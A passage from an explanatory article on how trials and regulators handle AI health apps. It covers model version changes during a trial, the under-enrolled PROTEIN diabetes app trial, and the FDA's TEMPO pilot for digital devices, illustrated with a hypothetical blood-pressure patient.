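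A dangerous message needs a separate procedure in which someone contacts the patient, finds out who else received similar advice and decides whether to switch the feature off. Under the US rules for device studies, an investigator must report an unanticipated serious effect of the device to the sponsor and the IRB within ten working days. That deadline is far too long to protect the next patient, so the protocol should require the messages to be turned off within a set number of hours.

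### When the model changes during the trial

A commercial chatbot's developer would probably replace its model during a one-year trial. This could change the advice to every patient, including advice that nobody meant to change. Adapting the advice to one patient is different if the app follows a fixed rule, which the investigators could specify in advance. For example, the app could suggest shorter walks if Ruth keeps skipping the long ones.

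The simplest solution is to freeze the version during the trial. Everyone in the AI group then receives the same product, so a difference between groups is easy to interpret. The investigators also have to freeze the instructions and medical sources, and get the model's developer to keep the old version running. By the time they publish, however, patients may be using a different version. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of 16 products authorised by the FDA, calls for randomised trials of the final marketed product and advises clinics to consider which version the evidence concerns. A freeze also needs an exception for safety, because no board would let a known fault go uncorrected until the trial ended.

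Alternatively, the investigators can amend the protocol each time. The ethics committee sees every substantial change, but the final result describes a mixture of versions. For harms, the mixture is roughly

observed rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂

where w is the share of the trial's time that each version ran and r is its yearly rate of harm. If the old model harmed 1 per cent of patients a year and ran for eight months, and the new one harmed 2.5 per cent and ran for four, the trial would report 1.5 per cent. A doctor who recommended the app on that basis would be underestimating the current danger by 40 per cent.

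A mixture of model versions can still be compared fairly with usual care, because both groups are followed over the same months. The comparison becomes less trustworthy if the company sees results by group and adjusts the model to improve them. My Way Digital Health received continuing reports and revised its software during testing. That was sensible in a small study meant to find and fix risks, but the study could not show how much any version improved patients' health, because it had no comparison group and the product kept changing.

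A third possibility is to approve a range of changes in advance. In US device law this is called a predetermined change control plan. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised it along with the product, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, asked the FDA in October to use such plans for generative AI (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

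The legal plan covers products on the market, not trials, but investigators could write a similar plan into a protocol. For Ruth's trial, they might allow a new model if it passed 2,000 fixed test conversations, missed none of the emergencies and still refused to change doses. A model that failed would not be used in the trial, and any new kind of advice would need a protocol amendment.

| Approach | What the result applies to | Main weakness |
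|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | One exact product | It may be obsolete by publication |
| Amend each time | A mixture of the versions used | A dangerous version can hide in the average |
| Approve a range in advance | Any version that passes the agreed tests | The tests may miss what matters |

For a product that changes every few months, patients probably need the result in the last row. That result protects them only if the tests can tell good versions from bad ones. Replacing a whole foundation model also fits awkwardly with the FDA's guidance, which expects specific changes that the maker can verify. An improved alarm for readings above 180 is such a change, while a new model may alter thousands of answers in ways nobody listed.

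After each model change, the trial could check its own tests by keeping a random half of the AI group on the old version. Comparing the two halves would show whether the new model affected average blood pressure, but would be unlikely to detect a difference in rare harms, since even the full groups are only just large enough for that.

### A trial that had approval and still failed

Approval does not ensure that researchers will answer the question a trial was meant to address. *Effect of a Personalized Mobile App on Glucose Control in Adults* (Lalama, Csanalosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PROTEIN app, which used AI to recommend meals and exercise to people with prediabetes or type 2 diabetes. The ethics committee of the Charité hospital in Berlin approved the trial in September 2020. It ran from June to December 2022, and the team registered it only after data collection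 had ended, citing administrative delays.

Lalama and colleagues state that they defined the outcomes before analysing the data. That may well be true, but readers can't confirm it from the registry entry. They would have to compare the paper with the protocol the ethics committee held.

The trial needed 300 participants and enrolled 27. Twelve stopped using the app after 12 days, and only two used it for the planned 12 weeks. One of the two main outcomes, healthier eating, was not reported because the dietary data were too patchy and the team had not chosen a validated measure beforehand. For the other, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range, the team compared periods with and without app use.

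That comparison lost most of the benefit of random assignment. People may open a diet app in weeks when they are already eating well, and the effect of eating well is then attributed to the app. Time in range was 4.2 percentage points higher during use, below the target of 5, and the paper rightly calls the finding exploratory.

Some of the protocol was good. The team used glucose data only from days with at least 70 per cent of the readings, and the app followed a fixed rule that cut recommended carbohydrate by 10 per cent for a week if glucose control worsened. The paper also lists every registered outcome that it does not report, with reasons. With little extra effort, an ethics committee could also have asked for proof of registration before the first participant joined and a small test of whether people would keep using the app.

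### Evidence before release or evidence in use

Trials like PROTEIN take years and can end with almost nothing. The FDA is now testing a different arrangement, TEMPO, in which selected companies supply digital devices to patients and collect evidence while the patients use them. TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a payment experiment in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. At 58, Ruth would be too young for Medicare unless she qualified through disability.

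According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four areas, one of which includes high blood pressure. The device must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. In return for data, the FDA may agree not to enforce its rules on premarket authorisation, investigational devices, informed consent and IRB review. Companies propose performance goals, a statistical plan and a schedule for regular reports, such as every six months. The FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

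The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that providers must obtain patients' "enhanced consent", which means telling them that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. This notice is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent committee that can reject a bad plan before patients see it.

On 22 July 2026 the FDA announced its first choice, Dexcom's programme of glucose monitoring and AI guidance. Cadence followed in August with HypertensionOS, which helps clinicians start blood pressure medicines and adjust doses within preset limits. Late that month, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had also chosen two mental health companies, for a total of four.

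Parks and Shick (2026), in *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation*, argue for the pilot as a middle course for companies that now limit their claims to avoid a long FDA review. TEMPO requires companies to have a working quality management system, so they must track and correct faults, which wellness app makers need not do. Both authors are consultants who draw on work with companies interested in the pilot, but the regulatory gap they describe is real.

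Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*, looked for studies of 45 software-based treatments that the FDA had authorised. For 24 of them, no results were public before the first authorisation, although the FDA may have seen unpublished data. Only nine had public results from a main randomised trial by then.

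Critics can cite the same study, because only 18 of the 126 studies in people that Amyx and colleagues classed as real-world or post-market evidence were randomised. Companies that promise to gather evidence later may therefore gather a lot of it without learning whether the product works. The FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. The Next Web raised the objection in its headline, *The FDA just picked its first company to sell an unauthorised device*.

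Data from ordinary use can be hard to interpret, as Cadence's figures show. MedTech Dive reported that, in a retrospective analysis of more than 23,000 people, blood pressure fell by an average of 7 points systolic and 5 points diastolic after 30 weeks. There was no comparison group, and clinics tend to enrol people when their readings are unusually high. If Ruth's usual level is 146 and she joined in a week when her readings averaged 152, they would probably fall by about six points without any help.

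It is also not entirely clear what companies gain by taking part in the pilot. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) thought the pilot lacked concrete detail about the benefits. Even Parks and Shick do not know whether data collected during use will count in place of a controlled trial when a company applies for authorisation.

Germany's fast track for health apps defers fewer requirements. After a three-month review, an app can get a provisional listing during a time-limited trial phase, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*. Proof of benefit can come later, but the app must already have a CE mark, which shows that it has passed the basic regulatory check. *Innovative Clinical Trial Approach for Evaluating Digital Medical Devices* proposes a statistical method for such schemes. Early results from a trial would justify temporary access,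 and a final analysis would combine the completed trial with data from use.

The dispute is narrower than it looks, because showing a benefit takes far fewer people than detecting a rare harm. If patients' readings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial needs only about 400 people in each group to detect an average improvement of 3 points. A company could do that before release. Detecting rare harms takes thousands of people, as in Ruth's trial, and most companies will have that many only after release. It would be reasonable to require a small randomised trial before release and use a scheme like TEMPO to look for rare harms afterwards.

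The FDA could also use TEMPO to test whether evidence from ordinary use can replace some trials. It asks companies for performance goals and a statistical plan, but does not list a comparison group. If participating clinics started using each device on randomly chosen dates, the clinics still waiting would serve as one. The agency could then compare the randomised estimate for each device with the before-and-after figure. Evidence from ordinary use could replace some trials if the two agreed closely for most of the 40 or so devices the pilot has room for, but not if the before-and-after figures kept showing falls of seven points where the randomised estimates showed two. The FDA would have to publish the results for every device, including those whose makers dropped out or never applied for authorisation.
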